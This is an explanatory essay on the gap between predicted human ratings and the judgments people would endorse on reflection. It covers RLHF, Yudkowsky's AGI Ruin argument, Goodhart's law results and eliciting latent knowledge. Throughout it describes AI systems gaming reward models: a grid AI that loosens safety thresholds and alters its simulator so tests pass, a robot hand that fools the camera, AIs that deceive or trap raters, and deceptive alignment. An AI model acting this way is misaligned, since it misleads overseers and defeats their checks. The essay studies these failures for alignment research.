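# Predicted human ratings and the judgments people would endorse on reflection

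## The rating a person gives and the judgment they would endorse on reflection

A human rating is the score or choice a person gives when asked to judge an answer, an action or an outcome. It records what the person approved of under the conditions in which they gave it, and they might take it back after a closer look. Developers often train AI systems on such ratings. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers also train models to predict them and use the predictions instead. Some writers on AI risk are reassured by how well this works. They argue that if AI systems can tell what people approve of long before they are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, developers should have a usable description of human values in time to build safe systems with it. How much the difference between ratings and considered judgments weakens this argument depends on how large the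 difference is and whether considered judgments are harder to predict.

In an invented example, a tenant asks a chatbot what a landlord may deduct from a deposit and how soon he must return the rest. The answer is fluent and confident. It gets the deductions right, but it gives the deadline as sixty days when the local statute sets thirty. A paid rater with about a minute per answer gives it 8 out of 10. If she had looked up the statute, she would have given it 5 and called that her real opinion. A model that predicts 8 is right about the rating she gave, but three points above the one she would give after checking.

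### How ratings become a training signal

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters first score many outputs, or choose the better of two. Developers then use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give an output. Finally, another AI system, typically a language model, produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can therefore use a limited number of human judgments to train a system on far more text than anyone could read.

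Raters can grade the system's own outputs as it learns, or they can score a fixed stock of descriptions, drawn from fiction or news reports, before training begins. Eli Tyre contrasts these options in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with John Wentworth. With a fixed stock, the system can't influence the ratings while people are giving them, though Tyre concedes that it could still learn to exploit the finished reward model. Either way, the reward model learns to predict what raters answered, so the correct prediction in the deposit case is 8.

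Papers often don't say what the ratings stand for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. It also describes a shift from human annotators towards synthetic data and language models acting as judges. Replacing the rater with an AI judge adds another layer of prediction and doesn't by itself settle whether to predict the 8 or the 5.

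### What reflection changes

A person's reflective judgment is the one they would give and stand by with more time, information and discussion, and without manipulation. Each condition could change the rater's score. With more time, she could reread the answer, and reading the statute would give her a fact she lacked. A colleague might point out that a tenant who relies on the answer's sixty days will wait a month too long before complaining, which she had not considered. Without manipulation, she would give the answer no extra credit for its confident tone. A view she would drop the next morning does not count as her reflective judgment.

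The reflective judgment is the rater's own answer to the same question on the same scale, given under better conditions. It is not an expert's opinion substituted for hers. It can still be wrong, since she could misread the statute even after an hour's study.

Haste explains the deposit case, but ratings can differ from what people want for other reasons. Wentworth's everyday examples in the dialogue with Tyre are mostly about happiness. He says that how happy people report being during an activity matches poorly with how happy they expected to be or later remember being. At a theme park, for example, queues might take up 95% of the day but only about 30% of the memory of it. He is partly recalling a psychology textbook he read long before, and the theme-park figures are his own impression, so this is more illustration than evidence. The rater who checks the statute in the deposit case has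 plainly improved on her first score, but a visitor who remembers the roller coaster and forgets the queue has not obviously made a mistake, so it is less clear which verdict on the day the visitor would endorse. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that one person might end up with different values depending on accidents of how they reflected, which bears on whether the judgment a person would endorse on reflection is well defined at all.

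### The ordering claim

Written out as premises, the argument from early prediction to safety runs as follows.

1. AI systems will predict human ratings accurately well before any of them is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. A system that predicts ratings accurately supplies a good enough measure of what people value.
3. Developers can use that measure to train or check more powerful systems while they can still correct their mistakes.
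4. Systems that developers train or check in this way will act in line with the measure, even once they are powerful.
5. So developers will have the means to make powerful systems safe before such systems exist.

Premise 1, the ordering claim, is about which ability comes first. It could be true without making anyone safer, because the conclusion also depends on the ratings being the right thing to predict (premise 2) and influencing how the resulting systems act (premise 4).

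Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued for something close to the first two premises. Barnett was arguing against researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. They had long stressed how complex human values are. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett took such stories to be about what MIRI called value identification, the task of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, accurately enough for a machine to optimize it safely.

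Barnett thought that by 2023 the language model GPT-4 was most of the way to such a function. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally typed. He thought it mattered that anyone could ask it, because a system that understood human values only in private might lie about them or stay silent. He expected that developers would soon be able to show a successor of GPT-4 an outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the reply as an adequate "human value function". He offered to bet against anyone who doubted this prediction.

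The timing of language understanding matters to this argument. Barnett guessed that MIRI's researchers had expected machines to understand natural language only just before they reached human-level general intelligence, too late to help. He quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceding this narrow point, that neither Yudkowsky nor the colleague had foreseen language ability as good as GPT-4's arriving so early, before AI could match humans in general science.

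Barnett, though, uses "adequate" to mean about as good as an average human. He says the function should reflect the judgments of ordinary people, and he rejects a higher standard as unreasonable and as a departure from what Yudkowsky originally wrote. As evidence, he cites the phrase "all the judgments you would make" from the essay about the genie, which he takes to mean judgments already contained in a person's brain. Yudkowsky also proposed that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Barnett treats this as an aspiration, not the minimum needed to avoid extinction.

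The phrase about the judgments you would make doesn't specify whether you would make them within a minute or after looking up the statute. The difference hardly matters for the genie and the broom, because people can quickly see that a flooded room is a bad result. A model that predicts their quick ratings will also predict their considered ones, so GPT-4's success with such cases is evidence for Barnett's view. It is much weaker evidence about outputs that look good at a glance and worse on inspection.

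The same goes for Grace's comparison with faces. She points out that image models, having learned from many examples, almost never leave out a nose, and writes that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might well carry them out better than she does. Her argument is more about how closely a system can copy a target than about timing, and it is persuasive about prediction error. But people recognize a face at once and do not change their minds after an afternoon's research, so the comparison doesn't address the possible gap between people's first judgments about values and their final ones.

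*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) gives a more recent version of the argument. Because developers first train AI systems on a vast amount of human writing, Carlsmith argues, the systems must grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty "at a very early stage". Natural selection, by contrast, could not point early humans' motives at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith also asks for less than Barnett does. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power, rather than a function that is safe to optimize without limit, and he thinks this goal tolerates more error. If he is right, the ratings need to be reliable only about a narrower range of conduct. Some of that conduct is easy to recognize, but a hurried rater is likely to miss deception.

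### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

Most replies to Barnett's 2023 post discussed motivation rather than the target. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human will "thumbs-up or thumbs-down". In his view, the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, not just into its predictive model. He compared good prediction to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are helpful but not the main problem. Barnett had anticipated some of this, saying that GPT-4 solved the problem of writing down what an AI should care about, but not the separate problem of making it care about human values.

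Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, gave a reason to expect the two to differ. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because an error in its picture of the world hurts its performance across many tasks. Wrong preferences have no comparable effect, since an AI can be excellent at astrophysics while indifferent to human welfare. A commenter writing as 1a3orn answered that developers choose what training penalizes, so they can penalize wrong preferences as heavily as false beliefs. That seems right, but training can only penalize what somebody marks as wrong, and the rater in the deposit case gave the error an 8.

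Other commenters doubted that prediction and preference are as distinct as Yudkowsky claimed. One asked what evidence from GPT-4's inner workings showed that it only predicted human preferences and did not have them. Stephen McAleese pointed out that developers can build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so whatever the language model has learned about human values is available to guide training. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training generalized well. He also cites the idea that evaluating something is usually easier than generating it. Checking a deposit answer is probably easier than writing one, but the rater still has to check it.

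Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, and argues only that early knowledge makes the motive more likely. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton makes a related claim about order within the training of a single model. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Wheaton considers this very unlikely if the model understands the goal its developers intend before it becomes strongly goal-directed. The sequence in premise 1 is different because it concerns what successive generations of AI can do.

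Whether a system that knows what people value will act on it is a separate question from whether ratings correctly describe what people value. A system could aim only at high ratings and still tell tenants that they have sixty days. Another could perfectly predict the 5 that the rater would give on reflection, but not be motivated by it. So even if the dispute over motivation were settled entirely in Barnett's favour, premise 2 would still need a defence.

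In a comment on Barnett's post, hairyfigment argued that making a language model more capable improves its predictions of what people would say. But to get the commands that a wiser version of us would give, on this view, someone would first have to specify what "wiser" means. Otherwise developers would just be hoping that the model uses the meaning they intended.

### Prediction error and the target gap

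A little algebra separates the two ways of going wrong. Write p for the predicted rating, r for the rating that the person actually gives, and s for their reflective judgment. The prediction error is p − r and the target gap is r − s. They add up to p − s, the distance from the prediction to the judgment that the person would endorse. Squaring and averaging over many cases gives

mean of (p − s)² = mean of (p − r)² + mean of (r − s)² + 2 × mean of (p − r)(r − s).

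The last part is the cross term, which is zero when the prediction errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the target gap.

Suppose that raters use a scale from 0 to 10 and that the reward model is typically off by 0.1 points, which is very good. Suppose also that on reflection a rater would stand by her score in 90% of cases and change it by 3 points in the other 10%, as with the deposit answer. The prediction error then contributes 0.1², or 0.01, and the target gap contributes a tenth of 3², or 0.9. With no cross term, the sum is 0.91, and the total error is its square root, about 0.954 points. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

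| Prediction error | Share of cases with a 3-point gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.954 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.950 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.949 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.678 |

Halving the prediction error, or even removing it, barely reduces the total error. Halving the number of cases in which the rater would change her mind cuts the total by more than a quarter. These numbers are made up, and the prediction error would dominate if the gap between ratings and endorsed judgments were small enough. But once a reward model predicts ratings accurately, further gains in accuracy don't show that it is getting closer to what raters would endorse.

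Collecting more ratings helps with only some kinds of gap. If raters err at random, some too generous and some too harsh, the average over many raters lands near the considered score. But if most of them fail to notice the wrong deadline, the average stays near 8 however many people answer. This is systematic error, in which raters tend to err in the same direction, and a good predictor of their ratings learns it too.

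The cross term can also work in the developers' favour. Suppose a reward model marks confident legal answers down slightly, scoring the misrated tenth one point lower than the raters do, so that the deposit answer gets a 7. It predicts ratings less accurately, with a typical error of about 0.33 instead of 0.1, but its distance from the reflective judgments falls from 0.954 to about 0.64. Training on ratings alone penalizes this lower scoring as an error and, with enough data, removes it.

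All these figures are averages over cases as they ordinarily arise. If one case in ten is misrated, a system that searches for whatever scores highest may land on misrated cases far more often than that. Yudkowsky's objection to learning from ratings starts from this problem.

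## Yudkowsky's argument that perfectly predicted ratings would be fatal

Yudkowsky set out the objection in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that the first AI far more capable than people will kill everyone. He thinks that if a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards its human operators would assign, the operators would die. His argument has four steps.

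- Raters make systematic errors, which Yudkowsky describes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable".
- The best predictor of ratings reproduces those errors.
- A system that searches hard for the highest rating finds the cases in which raters' errors push the rating up.
- Some of those cases are fatal.

A commenter on the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth gave an example of such an error. If asked how much society should spend to save one child dying of leukaemia, most people would say there is no limit, because that is the decent thing to say, but no health service could run on that answer. A model would learn this error quickly because it is easy to describe and nearly everyone makes it, and an AI that acted on it would spend everything on the first sick child.

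Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the territory, not the map. The errors are in the raters, so a smarter AI would only learn them more accurately. In this argument, he therefore accepts the ordering claim but disputes premise 2, that accurately predicted ratings are a good enough measure of what people value.

The third step is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it from the economist Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary policy to Keith Hoskin's rewording, which Marilyn Strathern popularized. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional kind, which is the mildest, picking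 the highest score on a noisy test selects partly for luck. Yudkowsky's fear is closer to the extremal kind, in which the highest scores come from unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal at all.

### Whether a trained system would aim at ratings

Item 20 is about what would happen if a system maximized ratings, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect training to produce such a system. In item 16 he argues that training an AI on an exact measure does not give it the goal of scoring well on that measure. His evidence is natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness alone and produced people who mostly don't pursue it.

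Wentworth makes the same distinction in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He says that item 20 alone is compatible with a world in which developers train an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, ask it for more of the happy ones, and get what they wanted. Someone could accept that maximizing ratings would be fatal and still think that training gives the AI a less dangerous aim. Wentworth attributes a hope of this kind to Alex Turner, another alignment researcher.

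Item 20 would still matter even if no AI ever cared about ratings, because developers can maximize predicted ratings themselves. They do this on a small scale whenever they generate many answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

Item 18 of the list describes a different danger, that an AI might get high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the raters. The argument in item 20 doesn't depend on the AI doing any of this, because raters can judge an option honestly and still be wrong about it.

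### Why a slightly wrong target might kill anyone

Tyre began the dialogue by saying he didn't understand item 20. He granted that a reward model trained on biased ratings would be wrong in some places, and that people would lose something of value there. But he asked why a model that is a little off, in a predictable direction, should be catastrophic.

Wentworth answered that "bias" is a misleading word, because it suggests data that are nearly right. He thinks that in many situations ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want. In his view, an approximation is safe as long as it is roughly right everywhere.

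A short calculation supports him. Suppose that no rating is more than half a point away from the reflective judgment. Then the top-rated option is at most one point worse than the best one available, since at worst raters overrate the top-rated option by half a point and underrate the best one by half a point. This holds however many options the system chooses among. A small *average* error gives no such guarantee, because a few ratings could be wrong by the whole length of the scale. Wentworth did allow that errors matter much less for options that are bad and also get low ratings, because a system looking for high ratings won't choose them.

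Tyre objected that much of Goodhart's law is about rough measures and not strange situations. When he was twenty, he tried to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted towards light, quick books, which are not unusual. The case still fits the calculation, because pages per day badly overrates easy books and so was never roughly right everywhere. Tyre did accept that a powerful AI would create options nobody has thought of yet, and that its measure of value would therefore have to hold up in situations nobody can list in advance.

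Tyre then made a better case for optimism. He imagined developers giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, with edge cases and near misses. Because his own idea of happiness is vague, the AI would only have to stay inside a region rather than hit an exact point, and a trillion examples might fix the region's boundary in every direction that matters. He wouldn't mind if the AI decided that people emulated on computers were as good as biological ones, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with figures that acted happy and had no inner experience. He hoped that enough examples would rule out that second outcome.

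Wentworth partly agreed. He thinks an AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels, and that an AI that aimed at this concept might turn out all right. He worries that training on ratings would make it aim at something else. Wherever happiness and the ratings differ during training, an AI that pursues the ratings earns more reward, so training favours it.

He gave examples of where that could lead. If the AI understood a rating as a person looking at snapshots of the world and giving a thumbs up or down, it would perfect whatever the cameras could see and do anything it liked with the rest. If it understood a rating as coming from particular people in a building, it might lock them into mechanical suits that pressed the thumbs-up button. Or it might fill the ratings database with thumbs up. The snapshots example illustrates item 20 better than the other two, which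 fit item 18 more closely because nobody in them misjudges anything.

Tyre replied that training would surely penalize such plans, since any rater would score the suits as terrible. Wentworth answered that an AI which understood its training would know when a test was simulated. It would not trap simulated people, because the real raters outside would give it a bad rating. Once deployed, it could trap the real raters, and by the same reasoning it would.

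Tyre remained only half convinced. He thought an AI early in training would have no detailed picture of how ratings come about, and might first learn simpler aims, such as not hurting people, which could then last. He noticed that this hope requires the AI to generalize by just the right amount, from "don't stab people" to "don't violate anyone's bodily autonomy", but not as far as "do whatever the raters would score highly".

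Tyre also asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters were omniscient. Wentworth said it roughly would, because the ratings would then agree with what they stand for in every training case, making the target gap zero. But he added that if happy people and ratings that indicate happy people always occur together in training, the training can't determine which of them the AI ends up wanting, and the two could later diverge. Some other influence, such as which aim is simpler, would determine which one it wants.

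Tyre considered a weaker condition, in which the raters know everything the AI knows. Wentworth thought this might be enough to make ratings non-lethal, but that developers who could see into an AI that clearly would do better to set its goal directly. Better-informed raters would therefore weaken the first step of item 20, but would not by themselves determine a trained AI's goal.

### How a search finds the errors

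An invented example shows why rare rating errors can matter so much. Suppose 1% of a system's options have a true quality of 0, but raters give them a 10. Raters score all other options correctly, and the quality of those options is spread evenly between 0 and 10. A reward model predicts every rating perfectly.

Someone who picks at random gets a worthless option 1% of the time. If the system instead looks at n random options and picks the one with the highest rating, it avoids a worthless pick only when none of the n options is worthless. This has probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of a worthless pick is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. When none is worthless, the system gets the best of n correctly rated options, whose quality averages 10n/(n + 1). The average quality of its choice is therefore 0.99ⁿ × 10n/(n + 1).

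| Options examined | Chance that the pick is worthless | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.95 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.22 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.62 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.07 |

A little searching helps a lot, but beyond about ten options, more searching makes the result worse. With 500 options, the one picked is almost always worthless, even though the raters still judge 99% of the options correctly. More accurate ratings only raise the number of options at which this happens. If one option in a thousand were worthless and top-rated, the chance of a bad pick would reach 99% at 5,000 options. A developer who used predicted ratings only to veto plans would select much less strongly for high ratings.

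The example depends on the worthless options getting the *top* rating. If raters gave them an 8, like the deposit answer, a search through 500 options would almost always pass over them and choose something that really deserved more than 9. So the dangerous errors are those that rate a bad option above the best accurately rated ones. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect such errors with a powerful system, which would search parts of the option space that people never consider. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a milder version in language models. Early in training, a high score correlates with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

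Showing that an outcome would be worthless does not show that it would be fatal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to supply the missing step. They consider an agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes, possibly one that developers learned from human choices. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold between these two.

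Marklund and colleagues then prove that if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold, the information the score carries about what the designer really wants must be at least D/p. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. If p is one in a million, the designer needs something like a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

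In their example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a large blackout much more likely.

The theorem's main weakness is its assumption about generalization. In the basic version, learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second version lets an agent generalize perfectly within a group of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Tyre's trillion examples were meant to work because people's concepts do carry over from one kind of case to another. The theorem makes the fourth step of item 20 more plausible for a score that generalizes badly, but it doesn't establish how badly a learned score generalizes.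 Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimization of even a low-information score can do better than not optimizing, which matches the rise and fall in the table.

### Noisy labels and pretrained models

Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a dialogue between two invented characters, the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia points out that neural networks tolerate bad labels well. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should then lead to death rather than slightly worse performance. She is challenging the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, that a good predictor of ratings must reproduce the raters' errors.

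Wentworth replied in the comments that item 20 was the standard answer. The network in Simplicia's example recovers the right digit because that digit is still the most common answer, while Yudkowsky is concerned with cases where most raters give the same wrong answer. Another commenter cited an experiment in which networks stayed accurate even when the labels were wrong in a consistent direction. Wentworth pointed out that accuracy stayed near 90% only while the correct label was the most common, and dropped to about 50% when a wrong label became equally common. He didn't think the experiment was much evidence either way, but he is right that the correct label has to be the most common. The deposit answer doesn't meet that condition if most raters miss the wrong deadline.

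The commenter also mentioned work at OpenAI in which a stronger model learned from a weaker model's labels. Wentworth estimated from the published charts that the stronger model was wrong about 34% of the time on language tasks, and that 28 of those points came from copying the weaker model's mistakes. Someone else objected that the two models would find many of the same questions hard, so the stronger one would have made some of those mistakes anyway. That objection seems correct, which makes 28 points an upper estimate.

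Davis conceded that a system that only modelled its raters could be lethal, since it might give a picture containing a bribe offer the label the briber wanted. But he thought that whether training produces such a system is an empirical question that we can't answer by reasoning about perfect learning.

Simplicia's other main argument is against the third step, the hard search. Language models get most of their abilities from predicting human text. Developers then train them comparatively lightly on ratings, and penalize them for moving too far from the pretrained model. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty becomes large if the trained model often produces text that the pretrained model would almost never have produced. In the table's terms, it is meant to keep the search near ten options rather than 500.

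Davis supported this with an experiment on summarizing text. As the researchers relaxed the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's actual preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimized summaries were full of triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Davis also observed that GPT-4 could suggest bribing the rater when asked how to get a good rating, but didn't offer bribes itself.

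Wentworth thought the summarization experiment measured the wrong thing. It judged summaries by human preference, so it could not detect cases where that preference was mistaken. The experiment shows prediction error, where a reward model's predictions diverge from real ratings, but gives no evidence about the gap between real ratings and the judgments people would endorse on reflection.

He also doubted that staying close to human writing keeps a model from exploiting raters' mistakes, since people's writing is full of ways to impress and mislead other people. An answer that confidently gives a tenant sixty days resembles much of what people write, so a model could learn to produce it with little penalty.

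Wentworth said that bribes don't work when the rater knows the AI can't pay. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. Only two people succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and the other, Wentworth, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had finished. He expects AI systems to exploit raters in similarly quiet ways, by repeating a falsehood the raters believe, citing references nobody will check, or recommending something that works well now but does great harm decades later, as leaded petrol did.

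This matters because Davis's deeper hope was that developers can study today's systems and fix what goes wrong before the systems become dangerous. Wentworth's examples are failures that nobody notices, so repeated testing would be slow to remove them. Davis granted that a civilization might eventually die from handing all its thinking to machines that told people what they wanted to hear, but he found that much less frightening than an AI that threatens its raters. His argument about pretraining is a good reason to doubt that current methods search hard enough to reach fatal options, but it doesn't contradict item 20, which is about what would happen if a system did search that hard.

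### When hard selection still yields value

A mathematical result challenges the third step more directly. In a comment on the Tyre and Wentworth dialogue, Thomas Kwa pointed out that selecting very hard on a flawed measure can still produce unlimited amounts of what one wants. He and Drake Thomas had set out the result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023). They treat the measure as true value plus an error. For ratings, this means r = s + g, where s is the reflective judgment and g is the target gap. The system keeps only options rated at least t, and t rises without limit. Kwa and Thomas assume that s and g are independent, so an option's quality has no bearing on how badly raters misjudge it.

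What happens then depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. With a normal distribution they become rare very quickly. Among values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. A very high rating is then unlikely to come from a gigantic error alone, and usually combines some error with some real value. If s and g are both normal with mean zero, the average value of s among options with rating r is

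r × Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(g)).

When true value and error have equal variances, half of every extra point is true value. Kwa and Thomas prove more generally that if the probability of an error falls faster than exponentially with its size, and true value has no upper limit, stronger selection keeps increasing true value.

Extreme values are rare in a heavy-tailed error, but much less rare than in a light-tailed one, so an enormous total most likely comes from one enormous error. If the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the value, the selected options are no better on average than options picked at random. Kwa and Thomas call this catastrophic, and a reader objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. They replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that nothing worse can happen if error and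 value are independent. Even this outcome is much less severe than the one Yudkowsky predicts.

Kwa and Thomas acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weak point. A reviewer of their post noted that an expert can usually tell how good an ordinary research proposal is, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, her opinion may have nothing to do with its quality. In that case, the error will not look like independent noise.

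A counterexample in the discussion shows how fragile the good result is. True value is normally distributed, and raters are right on average about options at every level of quality. Their judgments are noisy for middling options but perfect for very good and very bad ones. These raters misjudge fewer options than raters who are noisy about everything, but their highest ratings go almost entirely to middling options they overrated by chance, because a large error is more likely than an option good enough to deserve such a rating. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options levels off instead of growing.

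The worthless 1% of options in the table also violate the assumption. Raters are never wrong by more than ten points, so their errors have no tail, but all the errors fall on worthless options. True quality is also capped at 10, whereas the encouraging theorem applies only if quality has no upper limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence and work out what happens when value and error are both normal but correlated. The share of each extra point that is real becomes

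(Var(s) + Cov(s, g)) / (Var(s) + Var(g) + 2 Cov(s, g)).

This is positive whenever true value varies more than the error, which is the case they study. But if the value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, so that raters tend to overrate bad options, the result is −0.25. Each extra point of rating then comes with a quarter of a point less true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it the strong form of Goodhart's law when further optimization does harm, and the weak form when it is merely useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go with the lowest values, and selection drives true value down to its minimum.

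In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) revisit the penalty Davis relied on. They prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful. It can do this by very rarely producing an absurdly overrated output. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on ratings has worked as well as it has.

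Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, one on 30,000 random strings and the other on both random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. That is mildly reassuring, but they caution that the errors probably aren't independent of true value. The tests also looked only at the scores. Finding out how the errors behave would require comparing the scores with a better judgment of the same outputs.

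## Learning how raters answer or learning what they are judging

Suppose people label videos by whether they show an apple, and a system learns to reproduce the labels. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015) that the system might learn to predict which label a person would give, or it might learn what apples are, roughly as people do, and apply the word to whatever fits. The two systems would agree on ordinary videos, but not on a video of a written message that offers the viewer $100 to call it an apple. A good predictor of people's labels might call that an apple because some people would take the money, while a system that had learned what apples are would not, because the video contains only text.

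Yudkowsky's item 20 concerns a system that has learned to predict its raters, and Davis replied that only experiments can show whether training produces one. Christiano thought the answer would depend on what kind of simplicity the search for a system favours. A search for the shortest program would tend to find one that predicts people, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to find one that recognizes apples. This is plausibly because a short program can run long enough to work through a person's whole reaction to a video, whereas a small circuit has few steps available and does better to recognize the apple directly. Neural network training is not quite either kind of search, so this doesn't settle whether a network learns to predict people or to recognize apples.

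Ratings can also be wrong when nobody has bribed the raters. In a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, people compared recordings of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked to the raters like a grasp. Even a system that understood grasping perfectly might have made the same mistake as the raters if it had only the camera's view. Whether a system learns how raters answer or what they are judging matters more when it has information that the raters lack.

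### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some of them swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks perfect.

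To correctly predict the footage from a hacked camera, the predictor must represent the hack somewhere in its calculations. So the developers add a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on cases that people can check, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's account of events into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters agree whenever people would get the right answer, so they score equally well in training. But if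 an undetectable hack hides a theft, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor already represents what happened and the reporter only has to put it into words. But if the AI's model of the world is far more detailed than a person's, translating it could require a more complex reporter than imitating one person would.

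Systematic mistakes in the labels also favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, always because a reflection on the glass looks like the diamond. The translator's answers then differ from 50 of the labels, while the simulator's match all 10,000. Yudkowsky's argument starts from systematic errors like these. Random errors wouldn't give the simulator this advantage, because it couldn't predict them.

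Better raters don't remove the ambiguity, because a system can imitate a well-informed person as easily as a hasty one. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of collecting richer training data and argue that none of them solves the problem. Imitation is dangerous when even a careful rater would be wrong, as in the vault example if nobody could detect the hack. In the deposit case it would be harmless, because a system that imitated the rater after she had read the statute would give her reflective judgment.

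An honest reporter would also close only part of the target gap. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about diamonds and cameras because the answers are plain facts that people understand. A direct translator could report that the statute sets thirty days, but it would have no such fact to report about whether a theme-park visitor should judge the day by the queue or by the memory. Christiano and colleagues suggest, however, that honest answers to narrow factual questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI.

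### Attempts to get the honest answer

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would produce the translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") sorts 197 proposals into families and describes, for nearly every family, a situation in which training could still produce the simulator.

One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers differ between worlds that look the same on camera, on the reasoning that a simulator would give the same answer for both. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and generate different details each time.

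Another proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly. In one example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from saying the diamond was stolen to saying it is safe. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes such a predictor only slightly but greatly changes what it represents, so the honest reporter would be the one whose answers change abruptly.

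ARC was looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. These counterexamples show that nobody had a method guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce the simulator.

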